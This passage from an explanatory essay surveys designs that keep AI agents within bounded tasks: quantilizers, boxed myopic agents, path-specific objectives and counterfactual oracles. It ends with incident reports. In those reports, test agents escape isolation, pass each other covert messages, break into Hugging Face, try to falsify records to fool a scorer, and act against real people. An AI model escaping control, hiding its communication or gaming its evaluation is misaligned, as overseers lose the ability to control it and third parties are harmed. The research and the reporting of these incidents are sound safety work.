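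Such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign because it can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. A safe description of "cure cancer", though still hard to write, may also be easier than a description of everything people value. Yudkowsky thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He thought the main disadvantage was that it would tempt its users, who could give it new orders whenever they liked. In the discussion under the entry, a critic objected that people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical.

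Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a *task* as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The tomato goal is limited in space and time but not in effort, because more tomatoes are always better.

The entry shows how easy it is to get this condition wrong, using the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The cauldron is small, the deadline is fixed, and a few buckets are enough to reach the highest possible utility. But the broom maximises *expected* utility, and it can't be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Like the agent guarding its button, it can always make success slightly more likely, here by adding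 another bucket, so it floods the workshop.

Arbital's proposed fix changes the decision rule but not the utility function. If the broom accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can fill the cauldron and stop. The entry tentatively accepts this as a task. But plans that flood the workshop, or that fill the cauldron and destroy the world after 1 pm, also meet the threshold.

The limit also has to apply to the agent's parts. If one part of the broom's program maximizes memory efficiency, that part has an unlimited goal even if the broom's overall goal is limited.

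### Mild optimization

The broom caused trouble because of how it pursued its goal, so Arbital's *Mild optimization* treats the strength of optimization as a separate problem. A mild optimizer that has to paint one car pink paints it and stops, because it isn't trying to make tiny improvements to its score.

Mildness differs from low impact. An agent penalized for side effects might try as hard as it can to reduce them to zero, which could lead it to other strange plans, such as keeping people from fishing in the stream. If the designer's measure of side effects has even a small flaw, an agent that searches hard is more likely to find it. Arbital suggests combining a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve, a penalty for impact, and mild optimization of both, so that each can make up for some of the weaknesses of the others.

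A satisficing agent might still meet its threshold by building a maximizer. According to Arbital, this is because satisficing is reflectively consistent but not *reflectively stable*. The agent approves of its own way of choosing, so it has no reason to change, but it also approves of many others, so it has no reason to avoid changing. It can also maximize at any single step of its thinking, since the highest-ranked option is often as easy to take as any other good one.

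In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes a more direct way to restrict an agent with limited tasks: limit its material and cognitive powers. His principle is "don't run the search", rather than making sure that the search gives the right answer. In the greenhouse, the agent would never look for plans that involve the power company. But more power is useful for so many goals that the designer has to remove, in many places, the agent's reasons for seeking it. Similarly, Arbital says that agents that don't try to gather as many resources as possible can exist, but somebody has to build them that way deliberately.

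Arbital's *Limited AGI* classifies both task limits and low impact as hybrids of the two approaches. A task limit restricts the goal, and it also restricts optimization if every part of the agent tries to do only a bounded amount. The tomato goal has neither property.

### Boxes and useful answers

Another way to restrict an agent is to box it, leaving it very few channels through which it could affect the outside world. Arbital's *Boxed AI* covers physical isolation as well as attempts, similar to local goals, to design preferences that give a system no incentive to leave the box or manipulate its operators.

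According to the Arbital entry, the central difficulty is finding a channel that can't be used to manipulate people but still carries information valuable enough to change larger events. One extreme example is a system that reports only whether certain preselected theorems have proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. Another program can check the proofs, so the operators don't have to trust the system. This might be safe, but nobody knows how to use such reports alone to prevent a disaster.

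Yudkowsky introduces this example in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* through a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI system that only answers questions, and Bob. Bob points out that the system is safe only if its designers give it a stable goal of doing nothing except answering questions. That goal is hard to formalise, and if they fail, the system may pursue something else. So a proposal that limits an AI's actions may still depend on giving it the right goal.

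### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, gave limited optimization a precise mathematical form in her work on *quantilizers*, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She did not rely on the goal because a utility function may leave out things the operators care about. For example, an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't penalize one.

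A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible plan before any optimization. In the greenhouse, this could be how often human growers follow each plan. The quantilizer then takes three steps:

1. It ranks all plans by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best plans, up to a total base probability of $q$, and discards the rest.
3. It picks at random among the plans it kept, in proportion to their base probabilities.

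If $q$ is 0.01, the agent behaves like a grower on one of the best 1 percent of occasions. Write $P_0(a)$ for the base probability of plan $a$. The quantilizer's probability is

$$P_q(a) = \frac{P_0(a)}{q}$$

for the plans it keeps and 0 for all others. (If the last plan would take the total above $q$, only part of its probability counts.)

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost of plan $a$ that is never negative, such as the damage it does outside the greenhouse. The expected cost is

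$$\mathbb{E}_q[c] = \sum_{a\ \text{kept}} \frac{P_0(a)}{q}\, c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{\text{all } a} P_0(a)\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_0[c].$$

The inequality holds because the sum on the right includes more plans, and none of them has a negative cost. So the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The operator doesn't have to know the cost or include it in the agent's utility function.

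To apply this to an outside action, let $c$ be 1 if the plan includes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then the probability of the action. If growers take it one time in a million and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.01} = 0.0001,$$

or one in ten thousand. A maximizer would be certain to take the action if the best plan included it.

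The quantilizer reaches this hundredfold limit if every plan that includes the outside action is among the best 1 percent. If the action doesn't help the tomatoes, plans that include it are no more likely than others to be among the best, and its probability stays near one in a million. The full increase therefore applies to exactly the outside actions the agent has the strongest reason to take.

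The choice of $q$ sets the balance between performance and safety. Suppose again that the yields of possible plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100 kg. The average yield of the best fraction $q$ is then $100(1 - q/2)$ kg:

| $q$ | Expected harvest | Highest possible chance of the outside action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 kg | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 kg | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 kg | 1 in 10,000 |
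| 0.001 | 99.95 kg | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | almost 100 kg | 1 |

At $q = 1$ the agent imitates the growers. As $q$ approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer and the guarantee disappears. Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a higher expected utility without making some plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains this result.

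Arbital describes quantilizing as maximising utility against an adversary. The adversary can make some outcomes terrible, as long as the expected result of the agent's default behaviour stays within a fixed limit, so it can do the most damage to outcomes that this behaviour rarely produces. An agent that aimed for a single brilliant and unusual plan would be vulnerable, so it does better to spread its choices over many good plans. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer also has some protection against building a maximizer to do its work, because that plan can become at most $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the default behaviour.

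### What the bound needs from the base distribution

*The base distribution has to be safe.* If growers call the power company in 5 percent of months, the bound on the probability that a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ calls is 5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Safety also depends on how bad the rare plans are. If a plan with a base probability of one in a million does as much harm as losing a billion kilograms of tomatoes, the base distribution already has an expected loss of 1,000 kg, and the bound for the quantilizer is 100,000 kg. The operator also has to know that these plans are rare, and it would take about a million months of records to see a one-in-a-million event once.

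*It has to include good plans often enough.* The best 1 percent of what growers do will probably produce a fine crop of tomatoes. For a task that people almost never manage, such as curing a difficult disease, the best 1 percent of attempts may all be failures. A smaller $q$ would help but would weaken the bound.

Quantilization has to apply to whole plans. Suppose that taking over the village's electricity takes three steps, and growers take each step one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The base probability of all three is one in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can make any outcome at most a hundred times more likely, so if it chooses a complete plan for the month, the probability of a takeover is at most one in ten thousand. But if it chooses one step at a time, with the same $q$ for each, the probability of each step can rise from one in a hundred to certainty,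 and the agent could take over the electricity every month.

Even when the agent chooses among whole plans, the guarantee covers only a single run, so an operator with 10,000 greenhouses could still see one outside action a month on average. The quantilizer doesn't change the goal or cut any causal path. The grid still affects the tomatoes, and the agent still gains by influencing it, but the agent follows only plans that were already reasonably common.

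### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI could consist of many services rather than one agent with broad goals. Each service would deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, would be finished once it returned the translated text.

Drexler also disagreed that strong optimization always threatens safety. If developers optimize a system hard for a narrow task and penalize resource use, they may remove abilities and effects that the task doesn't need. In the greenhouse, an agent penalized for telephone calls would stop making pointless ones. But it would still make a call that brings in 3.6 kg for a 1 kg penalty, so his argument applies better to waste than to outside actions that help.

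Dividing the work among separate services can remove some incentives to control the outside world. Suppose one service in a tomato greenhouse waters the soil from a tank, using a battery-powered pump, and is scored only on how moist the soil is that day. It gains nothing by controlling the power grid. Another service deals with the power company to buy electricity for the heaters. The system still acts on the outside world, but in a part where people expect it and can watch for it. The incentive to control more of the outside world can still arise when services are combined, because the people combining them usually want more tomatoes and may reward whichever combination produces the most.

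### Thinking only about the task

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of design principles inside an online novel. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces it. The inhabitants of dath ilan, a fictional world, have worked out how they would build a limited AI system, which they call the Thing, if an emergency ever forced them to. Several entries restrict the agent to its task in different ways:

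- *Taskishness* bounds the goal in space and time, as well as the knowledge and effort it requires. The rule applies to every subtask, so the Thing may think for five minutes but never until it finds an answer.
- *Mild optimization* bounds the search. Every part of the Thing stops once it has a solution that is good enough, and none tries to find the best.
- *Bounded utilities and probabilities* keep extreme possibilities out of its decisions. If a plan looks good enough only because of an event with a probability below 0.0001 percent, the Thing should stop and report an error.
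- *Myopia* bounds time. Where possible, a separate copy of the Thing handles each stage of the work and doesn't look beyond the end of that stage.
- *Behaviorism* bounds knowledge of people, by keeping the Thing from modelling other minds in detail.
- *Domaining* bounds knowledge more generally. The Thing should learn only "what it needs to know to understand its task" and should mostly search for solutions within one subject at a time.

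A short planning horizon may not prevent long-term effects, so the list requires a separate component to check whether a plan made with a one-day horizon will have effects over the next year. The component returns only yes or no, and the Thing can't use its answers to shape a plan. Otherwise the Thing would search for plans that pass the check rather than plans that are safe.

Yudkowsky supports domaining because he thinks many of the threats come from reasoning that crosses from one subject to another. An agent that is designing a molecular tool, for instance, shouldn't be thinking about its operators at the same time. In the greenhouse, the path decision → office → settings → tomatoes still exists, so the agent would still gain by influencing the operator. But an agent that never thinks about the office can't plan to do so. In the terms of Carey's thesis, the agent can have an instrumental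 control incentive on the office without intending to influence it, because intent depends on what the agent believes about the world.

This protection depends on limiting what the agent can work out. Yudkowsky warns in *Limited AGI* that an agent can often derive a particular ability from more general ones, so it may reconstruct a subject that its designer left out. The 2022 list also says that designers should draw such boundaries by listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden.

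Even a perfect list of allowed subjects has to include whatever the agent must know to do its task, and some of that concerns the world outside the greenhouse. To water correctly, the agent needs to know the seed type, which is in the supplier's records. To keep the plants warm, it needs to know that the heaters run on grid power and that the grid sometimes fails. These facts give the agent most of what it needs to work out why calling the power company would help.

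## Which designs have cut the causal links, and what was proved about them?

An agent that knows all about the power grid has no reason to interfere with it if nothing it does to the grid can raise its score. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove the causal path that runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to its score, instead of limiting what the agent knows. One design seals the agent in a room and finishes the scoring before the door opens. Another gives no credit for effects that pass through a protected variable, and a third scores an answer only if nobody reads it.

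### A room whose door ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, designed to prevent *reward hijacking*. A system that learns from rewards may do its task well while it is weak, but a very capable one could take control of whoever gives the rewards and give itself the maximum forever.

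The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

An extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), includes a plan for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside a concrete box inside a second concrete box. There is a near-vacuum in each gap, and a Faraday cage around the outside blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it.

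During an episode, the agent can affect its reward only through what happens in the room:

text → operator → reward

It can affect the outside world too, but only after the operator has left:

text → operator → outside world → rewards in later episodes

The agent chooses its text to raise the current episode's rewards, which are all final before the door opens. No causal path runs from the text through the outside world to these rewards, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything outside.

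The design needs both the walls and the short horizon. Without the walls, a message could get out and bring help back before the episode ended. If the horizon were longer, the agent could persuade the operator to leave and arrange higher rewards for next week. Because opening the door ends the episode, the agent can affect the outside world only after its last reward for that episode, so the argument from time order applies. However, the operator is inside the room, so the agent still has an incentive to influence the operator's opinion of its work.

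The agent also has to learn its task. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all its actions. The probability of such an episode is

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\},$$

where IG is how much the agent expects to learn from it and $\eta$ is a constant. Since the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, there is only so much to learn, and the mentor's episodes become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any margin, however small, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the work, Cohen explained why a human does the exploring. An agent driven by curiosity would eventually have to try killing everybody, just to check that this didn't produce a high reward.

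### What the agent has to believe

The causal graph describes the real room, but the agent plans with a learned model of the world. If that model wrongly includes a path through the outside world, the agent may act on that path.

Experience may never correct one such mistake. The rewards for an episode stay in the computer's memory after the episode ends, and somebody could alter them there. Suppose the agent is considering two models:

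- In the *typed-reward model*, its reward is the number that the operator types.
- In the *stored-reward model*, its reward is the number that the memory holds a day later.

As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both models make the same predictions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{typed} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{typed})} \times \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{typed})}.$$

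The first ratio on the right is 1, so a thousand ordinary episodes don't change the odds. An agent that settles on the stored-reward model has a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that one can't infer good behaviour directly from a causal diagram with good properties.

### A prior that penalizes memory

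Since evidence can't distinguish the two models, Cohen and colleagues rely on the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it gives to models before it has seen any data. Each candidate model is a Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, which reads the agent's actions and writes predicted observations and rewards. During an episode, the machine can use only $\ell$ cells of memory. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but can't write predictions.

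The typed-reward model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and simulate outside events afterwards, when memory use isn't counted. The stored-reward model has to record the current reward before the episode ends, although that reward depends on what the operator does after leaving. It therefore has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which takes extra memory cells.

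The prior probability of a model is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\, \beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S},$$

where $S$ is the number of internal states the machine can be in, $N_S$ is the number of machines with that many states, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra memory cell multiplies the probability by $\beta$. If the stored-reward model needs 20 more cells but is otherwise similar, a $\beta$ of 1/2 makes it about a million times less likely than the typed-reward model. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the single most probable model and uses only that one for planning.

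To state what they want from this model, Cohen and colleagues define a *benign* one. A model tracks some real quantity $F$ if, whatever the agent does, the model's rewards have the same probabilities as $F$ has in the real world. The typed-reward model, for example, tracks the number that the operator types. The model is benign if it tracks a quantity for which there is no path

action in this episode → outside variable → $F$ in this episode.

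This is the same path test, applied to whatever the agent's model tracks rather than to the true reward. A model that tracks nothing recognisable doesn't count as benign.

The safety result depends on the *Space Requirements Assumption*: any model that is not benign, but predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour almost perfectly, needs more memory than the true model. Given this assumption, the *Eventual Benignity* theorem is

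$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, the chosen model is always benign}) = 1.$$

The proof combines three facts:

1. The agent's chosen model eventually predicts the results of its actual behaviour almost perfectly. This follows from an earlier theorem of Hutter's, if the true model is among the candidates.
2. As $\beta$ approaches 0, so does the probability that the agent keeps choosing models that need more memory than the true one.
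3. By assumption, an almost perfect model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

Once the effects in steps 1 and 2 have set in, the agent can't choose a model that isn't benign, because step 3 implies that such a model would need more memory than the true one, while step 2 implies that it would need no more.

The assumption does most of the work here, so Cohen and colleagues looked for some preliminary evidence. They used a public leaderboard for simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged robot walk. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median, and compared the width of its widest hidden layer with the number of variables that describe the task's state:

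| Variables in the task's state | Width of the network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

Larger tasks tend to go with wider networks, as one would expect if modelling more of the world takes more memory. But the tasks also differ in difficulty. The two with 24 variables are an ordinary and a hard version of the same walking task, and their networks differ fourfold in width. Cohen and colleagues leave the question open and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data of this kind.

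### What the boxed agent leaves unsolved

Even if the assumption is true, the theorem applies only after some unknown number of episodes. In the discussion of an early version, which had a different prior, Paul Christiano argued that a result about the limit didn't need a special prior, because a wrong model loses probability whenever it leads the agent to do something whose result it predicts wrongly, and so can mislead the agent only finitely often. Cohen replied that this would mean learning by trying out dangerous plans, which he wanted to avoid. Christiano agreed that avoiding such trials was a stronger aim, but wasn't convinced that the design achieved it, because other mistaken models could cause similar trouble before the limit.

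The 2021 paper has only an informal argument for the early episodes. The agent should soon learn that an open door means no more reward, and the mentor could make sure of this. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, which it never observes directly.

The agent is also impossible to build in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope designers of practical systems can copy the features that make it safe.

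Ending the episode when the operator leaves the room gives the agent a reason to keep the operator inside. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the agent will say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards.

More generally, the agent gains by being convincing, and gains by being correct only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely correct this fault by trial and error. For example, operators who discovered that one proposal was faulty could ask the agent for its best argument against the next. Christiano was more worried about competition, because people who got answers that merely looked good would fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

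The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Because it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat after getting the reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would hardly be credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. But an operator who wants to use the agent's answers can't rely on this defence.

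One variant replaces the reward with a measure of whether the agent has taught the operator something true. The operator reads the agent's text and then estimates the probability of some event, and the agent tries to make these estimates accurate. A log records which events happened. The agent's model treats this log as independent of the agent's actions, so the agent sees no way to tamper with it. This variant still needs the sealed room, because otherwise the agent could gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

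### Giving no credit for a protected path

One reader of the discussion wondered whether it might be enough for the agent to believe that the room works, even if it doesn't. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a related approach called *path-specific objectives*, which leaves the path through the outside world in place but excludes it when calculating the agent's score.

The designer chooses a set of variables $Z$ to protect and a default action $\bar a$. The score for an action $a$ is then

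$$U_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility that would result if the agent took action $a$ and followed the policy $\pi$ afterwards, but the protected variables developed as they would have under the default action.

If we protect the power grid, with "don't call" as the default, the call that loses 1 kg of tomatoes scores 95 kg, because the improvement in the grid doesn't count. Not calling scores 96 kg, so the agent doesn't call, just like the partial agent that treated the grid as fixed.

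The calculation must also remove indirect effects on the grid. If it removed only the arrow from the telephone call, the agent could still get credit for influencing the grid through the heaters' demand for power. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove every arrow into the protected variables from the action and from the rest of the state. This leaves no directed path from the action to any protected variable, so by the path test an agent that maximises this score has no instrumental control incentive on those variables.

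They tested the idea in a small simulated world, where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts but a person is blocking the short path:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
| Push the person | Person lands in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. With the person's position protected, the calculation assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. The agent then takes the long path and gets a reward of 1.

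Farquhar and colleagues also made the protected agent act at random one time in ten. If it accidentally pushed the person into the river, it then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent after the same subtraction. So the agent still responds to changes in a protected variable even though it has no incentive to cause them. But it also has no incentive to help the person out of the river.

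In their other experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues. They protected users' interests, but not users' loyalty to the service, by calculating scores as if those interests had stayed the same, had changed as they would under random recommendations, or had followed a simple assumed trend. On average over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as much as before.

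Removing the incentive wasn't enough to protect the simulated users from changes in their interests, because they became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations had some effect. More accurate recommendations changed interests faster because they showed users the same topics more often. Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced the change at first but led to more of it by the end, because it made the system more accurate.

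Path-specific scores can also be hard to calculate. Suppose running the heaters both warms the plants and strains the grid. Calculating the score requires the temperature with the heaters on and the state of the grid with them off. In a real greenhouse the heaters are either on or off, so no experiment can produce both at once. Farquhar and colleagues point out that beyond a single time step, measuring these effects requires a simulation or further assumptions.

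### When an unprotected variable goes along with a protected one

In 2020 Carey and colleagues proposed a simpler version for recommender systems, which scores posts by the clicks they would get if users kept their original opinions. Koen Holtman, who works on similar designs, gave an example where this helps in a comment under *Counterfactual control incentives*. A system plans a series of five posts. A user has a 50 percent chance of clicking on each cat post and leaves otherwise. The chance is 40 percent for the first panda post, but anyone who reads one becomes so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest.

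| | Five cat posts | Five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Expected clicks if opinions stayed the same | 0.97 | 0.66 |

An ordinary system shows pandas, while one that uses the second row as its score shows cats. Holtman added that if every available post changes opinions, the system will change them no matter which posts it picks.

Armstrong and Gorman's criticism in the post itself concerns variables that change together. In their example, a game company's system chooses opponents for new players and tries to maximise sales. A player who loses to somebody with a flashy, expensive sword may overrate that sword and buy one, although a cheaper sword works just as well. Even if we protect the player's opinion of the swords, the match also affects the player's knowledge of the game, and the system still gets credit for sales that result from this effect. Armstrong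 and Gorman argue that if knowledge and opinions tend to change together, the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the opinions.

The researchers behind the diagrams agreed in their reply that such side effects are possible, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" for this reason. Holtman suggested protecting the player's knowledge too, but pointed out that each further protected variable makes the system worse at raising sales, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to weaken the system.

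### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle* addresses the narrower problem of self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a forecast of crop failure that leads the operator to stop watering. To prevent them, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that a small, randomly chosen share of the answers be hidden from everybody. They call this an *erasure*.

- *If there is no erasure*, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people see its answer.
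- *If there is an erasure*, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let $F$ be the true value, $o$ the oracle's answer and $E$ the event of an erasure. If the score for accuracy is $-(F - o)^2$, the expected reward is

$$-P(E) \times \mathbb{E}\left[(F - o)^2 \mid E\right],$$

which is highest when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$. The best answer is thus the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the answer. If the greenhouse yields 90 kg in that world, predicting 0 kg would cost the oracle 8,100 points, even though a published forecast of 0 kg might come true. The answer can still influence its readers, but it can't gain any reward by doing so, as long as the oracle has no influence over when erasures happen.

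Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the companies would earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. With one, a company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5 for that company, because the company would then earn 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned only from cases where its forecast was erased before anyone read it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed inaccurate because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

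Such a forecast can be useful as a warning. If the oracle predicts a ruined crop, the operator can act to save it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), by Holtman, notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. In the paper's version of the oracle, the erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses to choose its answer, so people can read every real answer.

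In the original design, an automatic system must be able to judge the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure. People also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer is erased. The first oracle might expect them to read the second answer, and would then predict a world that this answer had influenced.

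Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. People read its answer before the reward arrives, so the oracle can still influence its reward through their behaviour, but it can't send them a long, manipulative message. Splitting a longer answer between two such oracles can undo this protection. If each sends five bits, together they can produce 1,024 different messages, one of which might be dangerous even if each half is harmless.

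### What the designer has to know

The main designs require different kinds of knowledge:

| Design | What the designer has to know | What the agent has to do without |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed agent | Every way that information can pass through the walls | Outside help during the episode |
| Path-specific objective | The causal graph, which variables to protect, and how they would develop by default | Credit for changing a protected variable |
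| Counterfactual oracle | How to check an answer automatically | Any action except answering |

The designer of the sealed room doesn't need to know how power companies or waterworks operate, because the walls block every route to the outside. A path-specific objective that protects only the grid leaves the agent free to influence the waterworks, the neighbour and the operator's office. The designer could protect every outside variable, but would then have to predict how the whole outside world would develop if the agent took the default action. Farquhar and colleagues add that some protected variables, such as people's beliefs, are hard to observe, and that choosing what to protect is partly a moral decision.

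The counterfactual oracle doesn't need a list of outside variables either, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. It is therefore suited to forecasting the harvest but not to running the heaters.

Mistaken beliefs about reward could undermine all of these designs. An oracle that thinks somebody might later raise its stored reward has a reason to manipulate its readers, even when the official reward is 0. An agent with a path-specific objective could have a similar reason to get someone to alter its recorded score. Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such beliefs with their prior, but neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a comparable result. For an agent that already exists, researchers would have to find out what it believes. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Everitt, Ward and colleagues (2023) ask how they could infer an agent's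 own causal model by combining behavioural experiments with studies of its internal workings.

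## Do present AI agents stay inside a bounded task?

In most of the runs that researchers have examined, AI agents (here, language models that work through many steps using software tools) stayed inside the bounded task. The exceptions come mainly from security tests, where an agent has to solve a puzzle on one computer system and can also reach others. Such an agent could gain from *outside resources*, such as other people's machines and accounts, or from *outside information*, such as somebody else's solution. It could also interfere with the *scoring process*, as the greenhouse agent would if it tampered with the operator's scale. All of these appear in the incidents below. It is harder to show that the agents did these things because they stood to gain from them.

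### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards. They got past the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

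The most detailed account of why they did it is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

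Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without touching its target. But they had read the paper and inferred that the scorer would check a record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool this check, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face.

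Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. It had AI tools label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
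| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. The scorer was the main one for about 60 percent of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent, so the earlier reading was partly right. On either reading, the agents wanted outside information. The path that most of them had in mind was:

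Hugging Face's servers → facts about the scorer → convincing disguise → score

Before the attack, the agents also took control of an outside resource, a rented cloud computer, which gave them freer internet access and later served as a base for the break-in. Some worked on the scoring process directly. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful tests of a way to do it. When agents explained this in their reasoning, their aim was always to trick the automated scorer, never people.

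However, the agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test looked only at the flag, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the one it had calculated. Once it had the flag, nothing it discovered at Hugging Face could raise its score further. A correct causal diagram of the test would therefore show no path from a better disguise to the score. The agents believed there was one, and Carey's definition of intent covers this kind of case. Designers who want to predict an agent's behaviour have to consider the paths it might wrongly believe exist as well as the real ones.

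### Real people in a simulated exercise

Later the same month, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, went outside their task without having to break out of an isolated environment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated computer networks. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

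In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, a model made by the company Anthropic:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

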